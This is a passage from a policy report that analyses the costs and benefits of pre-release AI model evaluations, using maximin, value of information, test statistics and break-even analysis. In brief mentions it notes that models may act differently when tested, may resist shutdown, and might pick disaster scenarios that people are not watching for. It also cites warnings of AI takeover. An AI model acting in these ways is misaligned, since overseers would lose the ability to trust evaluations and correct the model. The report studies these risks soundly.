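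His strongest argument against maximin is that budgets are limited, the problem Pindyck raised with his twelve catastrophes. A society that spent everything on catastrophes of unknown probability would have nothing left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic, even those with a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and choosing the safer option doesn't cause very large losses. In the example, these conditions give little support to a ban, because never releasing the model gives up $100 billion. But evaluating first instead of releasing untested gives up only $5 billion and improves the worst case by $950 billion. People often confuse these two decisions, but a regulator who asks whether an evaluation costs too much is usually choosing between evaluating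 first and releasing untested, and maximin then favors evaluating.

Tokson (2024) goes further in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calling AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin. Computer scientists had argued in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that governments already regulate dangers they can't quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. He supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have set basic safety requirements.

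Two parts of Tokson's argument conflict. If not releasing a model were an option, regulators who followed maximin literally would ban the model instead of adopting basic requirements. Tokson also relies on the claim that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. But if those estimates are good enough to guide policy, regulators can use expected value and don't need maximin.

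The claim about a majority is also doubtful. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to one such question in a large 2023 survey was 5%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 5% or less. Tokson's case for regulation doesn't need the higher figure, since in the example even a 1% chance of danger justifies evaluating first.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that two parts of international law, the precautionary principle and the right to life, oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about its probability. They hold that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse delay if waiting could have irreversible consequences. Their argument supports taking some action, but it doesn't determine how much an evaluation may cost.

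### Precaution has worst cases too

The main objection to precaution is that regulation can also lead to disaster. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that excessive rules kept nuclear plants from replacing dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also doubt that AI's possible harms are any more "infinite" than its possible benefits, since a powerful model might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

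The payoff table left this possibility out by giving "never release" a value of zero whatever happens. The next table adds a model that would stop a pandemic.

| | Benign | Dangerous | Would stop a pandemic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Evaluate first | 95 | −50 | 45 | −50 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin now favors evaluating first, because both of the other options could end in catastrophe. The objection is therefore much stronger against bans than against short evaluations. It would defeat the case for evaluation only if the delay allowed almost the whole pandemic to happen. Critics of regulation should also have to show that their worst case is realistic, as Gardiner requires, and explain how the delay would lead to the disaster.

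Farber's weighted rule deals with the objection more directly because it guards against missing the best case as well as suffering the worst. It therefore treats a technology with enormous possible benefits more leniently, unless the official applying it is very pessimistic.

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis rejects any regulation aimed at existential risk. He argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable. He also argues that national rules might strengthen rogue nations, and that no treaty would work because countries could not verify that others had stopped. He would rather subsidize the development of safe AI, which would also build knowledge of the dangers.

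His first argument works better against bans on research than against evaluations, because testers examine a model that already exists and don't have to predict where a line of research will lead. Many skeptics still share his view that the risks are not imminent, but it is much more contested than it was in 2022. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November, Christiano was warning that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

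McGinnis's point about other countries is harder to answer because it depends on how widely the technology spreads. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts, 46% expected frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. If it remains with a few, a few governments could cover most of the danger. If it spreads, an evaluation law would cover a shrinking share of the danger, though it would still apply to the models under its jurisdiction.

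Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to regulate well later. They would let governments spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers, as long as this didn't slow innovation. An evaluation that doesn't delay a release fits this plan because it produces the information that regulators would need.

Their reasons are less convincing than the plan. They argue that a 5% chance of helping would justify the money "a thousand times over", but nobody has measured that 5% any better than the chance of catastrophe. They also assume that AI will probably turn out well because most new technologies have. Keynes warned against this habit of treating past experience as a reliable guide to a future that people know very little about.

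### Can the uncertainty be narrowed?

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe cover almost the entire possible range. According to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy at about 99%. Part of the gap exists because experts are estimating different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many don't specify a time period, and that some mean human extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control.

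The estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median estimate was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because some gave very high numbers. When organizers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the median was about 50%. This seems to be mainly because worried people were more likely to attend.

Agreement doesn't prove knowledge either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey question and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree because they learned from much of the same writing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She was responding to Anthropic's head of alignment science, who had put the chance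 that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. She is right that these numbers are judgments rather than measurements, but an estimate near zero is also a judgment.

Discussion alone does not seem to resolve disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong prediction records, put it at 0.12%.

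If those figures were the chance that the model in the example is dangerous, the skeptics would release it untested and the worried group would evaluate it first. As with Weitzman's fire insurance, one mistake would be much more expensive than the other. Evaluating would waste about $4 billion if the skeptics were right, while releasing untested would be $186 billion worse than evaluating if the worried group were right. A regulator who gave the worried group's figure a weight of just over 2% should therefore evaluate first. The comparison is only an illustration, because the figures are forecasts for all AI over the rest of the century, not for one model.

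Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests why the two sides find it hard to agree. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that might resist control. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. This doesn't show that learning about these ideas would make people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to study them. Only about a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

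Some of the disagreement should shrink as events unfold. In its mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives their median answers for two rates of progress up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
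|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2030 everyone will know which scenario is closer to the truth, so one source of disagreement will largely disappear. The institute also questions the same panel repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this could help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence. But better evidence won't necessarily produce one agreed number. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the variation in the panel's forecasts came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty.

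Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. This category is broader than the one in California's law because it includes transport accidents and military errors. If these events happen as often as the forecasters expect, insurers and regulators will be able to estimate probabilities from past events, as they do for fires.

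No such record will exist for human extinction, but researchers can test some of the beliefs behind the forecasts. For example, Field's two groups disagreed about whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, and researchers can check whether current models resist being turned off.

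## What an evaluation is worth as information

An evaluation reduces risk only by allowing a better decision. If biologists find that a model can help beginners make a pathogen, the model stays just as dangerous until somebody withholds it, repairs it or limits who can use it. Earlier examples left out this decision by assuming that a $2 million test, together with fixing whatever it found, would halve the chance of disaster. Economists can calculate the benefit of an evaluation as its value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the test result instead of before.

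### A test worth $685 million

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost $100 billion, and withholding the model would cost $2 billion in lost benefits whether or not it is dangerous. Without a test, the developer should release the model, because the expected cost of releasing it is $1 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of withholding it.

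Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 models like this one.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Passed | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |

Withholding a model costs one fiftieth as much as a disaster, so it makes sense only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. The developer should therefore withhold the flagged models and release the others. Withholding the 575 flagged models costs $1,150 billion, and releasing the 20 dangerous models that were not flagged costs $2,000 billion. The total is $3,150 billion, an average of $0.315 billion per model across all the models, withheld and released.

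value of information = expected cost of the best choice without the test − expected cost of the best choices with it

= $1 billion − $0.315 billion = $685 million

The value of the information from this test is the most anyone should give up for it, including any delay and harm from the testing itself. Computing, staff and auditors cost a few million dollars at most, so only a long delay or a serious accident could make the test not worth running.

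A shorter formula shows where the $685 million comes from. Let *p* be the chance of danger, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model, *W* the cost of withholding, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. If the developer would release an untested model and withhold a flagged one, the test is worth

*s* × *p* × (*L* − *W*) − *f* × (1 − *p*) × *W*

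The test's value is the gain from catching dangerous models, here $784 million, minus the loss from false alarms, here $99 million. If the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, the gain falls to $196 million and the test is worth $97 million. If it catches fewer than about 10%, the test is worth nothing, because a flag is too weak as evidence to justify withholding the model.

The answer also depends on how dangerous the model seemed before anyone tested it.

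| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without the test | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | $0 |
| 0.5% | Release | $293 million |
| 1% | Release | $685 million |
| 2% | Either | $1,470 million |
| 5% | Withhold | $825 million |
| 10% | Withhold | $0 |

In the first row, even a flagged model has only a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should release it anyway. In the last row, a model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should withhold it whatever the result. The test is most valuable when the choice between releasing and withholding is closest, so a higher risk can make it less valuable.

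Testing models that seem dangerous is still worthwhile if the test is better. At a 10% chance of danger, a test that caught 95% of dangerous models would be worth $1.2 billion, and a perfect test would be worth $1.8 billion.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, used the value of perfect information as an upper limit on spending for research into global catastrophic risks (GCRs). Real research never removes all uncertainty, so a study isn't worth funding if it costs more than perfect information would be worth. Barrett ranked safety measures by how much risk they remove per dollar, which avoids putting a dollar value on preventing a catastrophe. Published estimates of that value ranged from $10 billion to infinity. He also recommended studying the major risks together, because some measures help with several of them. Food stockpiles, for instance, could save lives after a nuclear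 war or an asteroid impact.

The $685 million figure is based on the assumption that people care only about the average cost. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this measure from two others that allow for attitudes to risk: the expected gain in utility and the highest price a person should pay to learn the answer. The paper advises against using the gain in utility to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

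### Results that nobody acts on

The calculation assumes that whoever sees the result weighs everyone's losses. A developer might bear the full $2 billion cost of withholding a model but only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, because it could go bankrupt before paying the rest. It would then lose $10 billion from releasing a dangerous model, and would withhold only if the chance of danger was above 20%. A flagged model has a 13.9% chance, so the developer would release it anyway, and the test would be worth nothing unless somebody else acted on the result.

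A law that requires testing but leaves the release decision entirely to the developer could therefore achieve very little. Publishing the results helps if customers, insurers or regulators respond to them. A rule that sets in advance which result will stop a release helps more. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and urged companies to set up processes that make the results of risk assessments affect decisions.

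### Why an unlimited loss argues against testing

The argument in this subsection was derived for this report and is not a published result. It uses the test that catches 80% of dangerous models, keeps the chance that a model is dangerous at 1%, and changes only the size of the loss.

| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Best choice without the test | Best choice if the model passes | Value of the test |
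|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Release | Release | $0 |
| $100 billion | Release | Release | $685 million |
| $200 billion | Either | Release | $1,485 million |
| $500 billion | Withhold | Release | $885 million |
| $1 trillion | Withhold | Withhold | $0 |

As the possible loss grows, the value of the test first rises and then falls. A model that passes still has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. Once the possible loss exceeds about $943 billion, the expected loss from releasing a model that passed is greater than the cost of withholding it, so even a clean result doesn't justify a release.

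A better test raises this ceiling. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models, a clean result could justify release for losses up to about $19 trillion. If the loss were the $4.8 quadrillion value of all American lives, the test would have to miss fewer than 1 in 25,000 dangerous models. If the loss has no limit, any chance of a miss makes the expected loss from release infinite. No imperfect test could then justify release, so an unlimited loss is a reason to abstain rather than to evaluate.

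This is consistent with the earlier finding that, under the dismal theorem, a slightly protective evaluation passes a balancing test at any price, because that finding compared only releasing a model untested with releasing it after a test. If the developer can also withhold the model at a finite cost, withholding is better than either. Someone who defends an expensive evaluation by calling the possible loss infinite is therefore arguing, perhaps unintentionally, for a ban.

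The derivation fails if withholding the model could also lead to an unlimited loss, for example because a careless rival would release something worse. Comparing expected costs then can't show which choice is better. The derivation also doesn't cover a test that never misses a dangerous model, but no finite number of trials could prove that a test was that reliable.

### What a clean record can show

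Developers often want a test to show that a model hardly ever fails. If a model fails with probability *q* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

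| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at an assumed $1 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $3 billion |

Even a failure rate of 1 in a million may not be safe enough for a popular product. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

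The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another. Suppose a tester asks 3,000 questions 1,000 times each, and the model fails on a given question either every time or never. The 3 million trials provide only 3,000 independent pieces of evidence, so the bound is 1 in 1,000. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers who see no harm should ask how thoroughly they looked for it. If the people or programs grading a model's answers detect only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

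Many AI safety tests are much shallower. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a common kind of benchmark that takes one or three answers to each question, using a setting that makes the answers as predictable as possible. This takes little computation and lets testers cover many kinds of danger, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model would fail if people kept asking. If answers vary at random, three safe answers to a question are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% on that question. The paper proposes asking the same questions many times, with the number of repeats set in advance. Testers can then choose how precise the estimate should be, though halving the upper bound on the failure rate requires twice as many trials.

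Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical uses of software often require more reliability than engineers can achieve, and even more often require more than they can demonstrate. One of their calculations assumes that failures happen at a constant but unknown rate, and that people start with no reason to favor one rate over another. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *u* hours is

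*t* / (*t* + *u*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be 99% sure of a billion failure-free uses, a developer would first need 99 billion failure-free trials.

Commercial aircraft designers aim for less than a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight, as Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying around the clock. Designers rely mostly on other evidence, such as analysis of how each part can fail. For AI, Navaie argues that stronger evidence should be required as the possible harm gets worse or harder to reverse. He doesn't recommend the aviation target, because AI developers lack both the failure records and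 the well-defined list of failures that would give it meaning.

Developers can partly solve this problem by combining safeguards. If a model and a separate filter each let through 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, only 1 in a million gets past both. Testers could check each safeguard with about 3,000 trials. But the same cleverly worded request may get past both. If the filter fails in a tenth of the cases where the model fails, 1 in 10,000 requests gets through, which is 100 times as many. To rule this out, testers need to check the filter on the rare requests where the model fails. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to prove the highest levels of reliability.

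More trials cannot fix every problem, because models may behave differently when someone is testing them. A long record of small failures is also little help in estimating the size of the largest, because, as Weitzman points out, finite data never make a fat tail thin.

These limits apply mainly to proving that a danger is absent. Finding a common danger takes far fewer trials. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 of every 100 attempts, 300 trials have a 95% chance of revealing it. A modest evaluation can therefore give a developer good reason to stop a release, even if it could never prove the release safe.

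### From test scores to harm

The example assumed an 80% detection rate, which would be difficult to check because researchers would need models they already knew were dangerous. They could build some on purpose, but if they built ten and the test caught eight, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The value of the test would then be between about $340 million and $860 million. Even this range assumes that models built to be dangerous are as hard to catch as ones that become dangerous by accident.

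*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether models choose from a list of answers or write their own, and that changing the format can reverse which of two models looks safer. The paper recommends reporting both formats and testing models inside the "scaffolding" that customers will use, meaning the software that lets a model plan and carry out tasks. Some models' safety scores were about ten times as vulnerable to scaffolding as others'.

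*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity, concludes that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a model has a capability, not how likely people are to use it or how much damage would result. Even a perfectly measured score is therefore not a probability of harm. A model that is skilled at hacking causes no loss if nobody attacks with it or if the targets are well defended. A modest improvement could do great damage if it brought in thousands of new attackers.

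Experiments with people measure something closer to real harm. In a RAND study from 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of researchers play terrorists planning a biological attack, and found that access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found other ways to use the model. Models have also improved a great deal since the RAND study, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. An experiment like this can measure one step towards a disaster, but someone still has to estimate the others.

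Researchers also can't check predictions of AI catastrophes against past ones, the way insurers can with floods. Smaller incidents help less than they might, because developers report them selectively and databases of software flaws rarely record whether an attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect comparing attacks made with and without AI to get harder as criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, since fewer attacks will be made without it. So there is good evidence that evaluations can detect some dangerous abilities, but very little that their scores predict how much harm will follow.

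### Building a risk estimate from its parts

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the missing steps. Members of their own team proposed both, so the comparison is not independent, but they are frank about the weaknesses.

The first, by Murray and colleagues, breaks a scenario into parts. For cyberattacks, analysts start with past data on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. They then ask experts how much a model with a given test score would change each part, and simulate the scenario many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

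For example, suppose 100 criminals each attempt two attacks a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubled all four numbers, the expected loss would be 16 times as large, or $160 million. An evaluation that measured only the chance of success would detect only one of the four doublings.

The result depends heavily on how the parts are related. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of an attack's five steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is about 3%. But a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If it can complete either all of them or none, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, even though abilities tend to improve together.

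The second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts can include the defenders' precautions and estimate the chance that a threat crosses some limit, such as a level of damage that would trigger an audit. But the number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, and experts have little data to estimate any of them. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing tactics after an attack.

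Many estimates of either kind are probably too low, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios. Such a lower bound can still be useful if it already shows that releasing a model untested is riskier than it is worth, since adding more scenarios will only strengthen that conclusion. It can't show that a model is safe. It also can't show that testing is better than withholding the model, because a test that is valuable at a 1% chance of danger may be worthless at 10%.

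Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the expected damage, but one precaution reduces it more than another in all of them, a regulator can still act on that ranking. Researchers can also check individual parts of a risk model with experiments, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Some analysts use AI systems in place of scarce human experts, but then the estimates of the danger come from the same kind of system that might be dangerous.

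### Disasters that nobody has imagined

Every method so far needs a list of things that could go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for AI this list is the biggest gap. People tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen. As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", which combines storytelling with insurance.

The model for this is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. One scenario described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and gave the street corner, the time and the wind direction. Nothing like it had ever happened, but the detail let insurers work out which customers would be affected.

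For AI, one group would write a detailed account of a catastrophe that no one had imagined before. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The first group would add the result to a running total, publish it and write another account.

A scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $50 billion adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. If analysts without such a program would think of this scenario only 20% of the time, they would underestimate the expected yearly loss by $40 million on average.

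Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to control fear as well as complacency. The writers can describe the end of the world, and the underwriters can reply that it has almost no chance of happening. Carpenter and colleagues warn against responding to every horrifying story with the tightest restrictions. They note that assigning an infinite loss to one imagined event could make AI's risks outweigh any benefit.

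The stories could also make evaluations more useful. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. If a story depends on a model giving a beginner reliable laboratory instructions, testers know what to measure, and the developer knows what to block if the model can provide them.

The method has serious limits. The mathematics assumes that the average loss is finite, which anyone who believes the dismal theorem applies would dispute. It also assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about the size of a loss average out to zero, which nobody can check without real disasters. It treats disasters as independent, although one newly discovered flaw could lead to a series of attacks. Publishing the stories might give criminals ideas, and a hostile AI system that knew which scenarios people were watching for might choose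 another. People will also fail to imagine some disasters, however many stories they write.

The program itself buys information, so it should continue only while the next story is worth more than it costs. Carpenter and colleagues derive such a stopping rule, but concede that the best time to stop may never come if people keep thinking of new dangers. They suggest trying the method to find out whether it works, which seems reasonable because it needs mainly writers and insurers. The method's numbers would still be guesses, but other people could examine the story behind each one.

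### Waiting before an irreversible step

People can learn before choosing by waiting as well as by testing. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be slower to do something they can't undo. Someone who floods a valley for a dam can't restore it after discovering what was there, but if they wait, they can still build the dam later. Comparing only building now with never building leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, often called option value.

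Publishing a model's weights is a similar step, since nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication would bring $2 billion of benefits, with a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Publishing now has an expected gain of $1 billion over never publishing, so an analyst who compares only those two options recommends publication. The developer could also keep the model on its own computers for a year, let customers use it there, and then decide whether to publish. Assume that the year's delay costs $200 million, that the developer can shut the model down before any serious harm occurs, and that watching it in use is as informative as one of the tests described earlier.

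| What the developer learns in a year | Value of the information | Cost of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $980 million | $200 million | $780 million |
| As much as from the 80% test | $685 million | $200 million | $485 million |
| As much as from the 20% test | $97 million | $200 million | −$103 million |
| Nothing | $0 | $200 million | −$200 million |

Waiting is worthwhile in the first two cases, even though publishing immediately would have passed an ordinary balancing test. In the last two, waiting loses more than it gains. Irreversibility therefore justifies a delay only if someone expects to learn something during it that could change the decision.

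Limited releases are attractive partly because they can supply evidence that a laboratory can't. If 10,000 customers each use a model ten times a day, they produce 3 million real uses in a month. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in a million if the developer would notice every failure and saw none. But learning this way is sensible only for failures that people can survive and correct.

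Carpenter and colleagues cite an economic model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which adoption of a risky new technology should be slower when a disaster would do more damage. The case for waiting is weaker if delay also does irreversible harm, as it would to patients who die waiting for a drug. An analyst who counts the option value of holding back an AI model should also count the options that delay eliminates.

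## Reaching a judgment that can be defended

A regulator deciding whether an evaluation costs too much usually can't estimate how likely a disaster is. In a break-even analysis, the regulator instead works out how much risk the evaluation must remove to justify its cost, then asks whether a reduction that large is plausible. This still takes judgment, but judging whether a risk is above some level is often easier than estimating its exact size.

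### Break-even analysis in American rules

Cass Sunstein ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, from 2009 to 2012. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends break-even analysis for agencies that can't quantify a rule's benefits. One example is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million but could quantify only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. For the rule to break even, the remaining benefits had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. They included sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children, protecting disabled and old people, and making it easier to park. People can still disagree about whether these benefits are worth $355 million, but break-even analysis makes clear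 what they disagree about.

Security officials face a problem similar to AI regulators', because a prevented attack leaves little evidence of the damage it would have done. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated that the extra US security spending since 2001 would be worth its cost only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year that would each have done about $100 million of damage, as the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 might have. They concluded that the spending was excessive. But it would also break even if it stopped one $1 trillion attack every six years, so the conclusion depends on the size of the attack people fear.

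The same analysis applies to the environmental rule in the *Entergy* case. The rule cost $389 million a year and had $83 million in counted benefits, which left out the value of more than 3 billion fish and shellfish. For the benefits to equal the cost, those animals had to be worth about 9 cents each if the rule saved them all, or 18 cents if it saved half.

Sunstein suggests three ways to judge whether a break-even figure is plausible. If an agency can defend a lower bound on the benefits that exceeds the cost, it doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, it may be able to compare the benefit with something that already has a price, such as a small reduction in the risk of death. If neither works, the agency should identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. Sunstein calls this "conditional justification", and it is probably the best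 justification most AI evaluations can get. He concedes elsewhere that break-even analysis falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis.

In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably set bounds on it. He points out that agencies failed to anticipate terrorists using passenger jets as weapons, or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. He also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose a measure breaks even if it prevents $10 million of harm. If there is a 90% chance that the harm is $1 million and a 10% chance that it is $500 million, the harm is probably below the break-even point, but the average is about $51 million. The regulator should therefore compare the measure's cost with the average harm.

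Farber also complains that break-even analysis encourages officials to see a choice as yes or no. A measure that passes the test may still be weaker, or more expensive, than the best one available. When the Department of Justice proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons, the standards passed so easily that commentators asked for stronger ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber considers dubious.

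### What federal guidance now recommends

Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, sets out how to do this in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB recommended break-even calculations, which it called "threshold analysis". Farber notes that OMB treated them as one aid to a decision, while Sunstein would let them settle nearly every case in which an agency can't fully quantify costs and benefits.

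The Biden administration replaced that version with OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, reports that OMB now warned agencies that a figure for net benefits could be misleading if analysts had priced only some of the effects. This was good advice for AI, where analysts usually can't price a prevented catastrophe the way they can a lost sale.

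In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version of the Circular and reinstate the 2003 one (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The 2003 version appears to still be in force. Agencies must still do the analysis, though people continue to dispute that requirement. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes two researchers at the Tax Law Center who want tax rules excused from it. A federal agency that wrote rules for AI evaluations would therefore have official support for using break-even analysis. The Circular doesn't bind states or companies, but they can use the same method.

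Some supporters of AI regulation fear, with some reason, that cost-benefit review could block rules on frontier models. Sunstein observed in 2014 that courts seemed to want a high degree of quantification from financial regulators, who also try to prevent rare disasters. If judges wanted a measured probability of an AI catastrophe, no agency could supply one.

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, identifies a less obvious bias. OIRA reviews the rules agencies propose, so an agency has to defend acting but almost never has to defend doing nothing. Livermore thinks government is more likely to make catastrophes worse, including those from AI, by failing to act than by acting. He proposes that OIRA look for worthwhile precautions that agencies have neglected, as it did under George W. Bush when it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act. Break-even analysis suits this purpose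 because it can test a decision not to regulate as well as a decision to regulate. If a rule is worthwhile when it lowers a risk by at least 1 in 20,000, an agency that declines to adopt it should explain why it expects a smaller reduction.

The 2025 order may be a bigger obstacle than the Circular. Under its ten-for-one rule, an agency that adopts a new regulation must identify ten others to eliminate. An evaluation rule could pass any balancing test and still fail because the agency had nothing suitable to repeal.

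### Numbers with reasons beside them

Some people would avoid these calculations by adopting the precautionary principle. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, rejects this. It imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious flaw that its trials missed. A regulator who considered only the worst case would refuse to approve it. In a pandemic, the same rule can't guide the choice of policy, because no policy eliminates the worst case. The essay adds that cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in government that an attempt to replace it would probably fail.

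Phillips-Robins also calls deep uncertainty incoherent as a guide to policy, citing Friedman's argument that every choice implies some probability. Both sides of that dispute can use break-even analysis, because it shows the probability a decision implies without treating it as a measurement.

When a result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, he wants the agency to make a plausible case in words as well as numbers. One of his reasons is that extravagant claims deserve extra suspicion. An official can believe that a program will save ten lives, but if somebody calculates that it will save billions, a mistake in the calculation is a likely explanation. Regulators should be equally suspicious of a developer who claims that a short delay would cost the world a trillion dollars in lost cures.

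The case for an AI evaluation, put in words, would describe how the danger could arise, what the test would reveal and what somebody would then do. If nobody can explain these things, a favorable ratio of benefits to costs probably comes from assuming a large loss.

### Eight steps toward a finding

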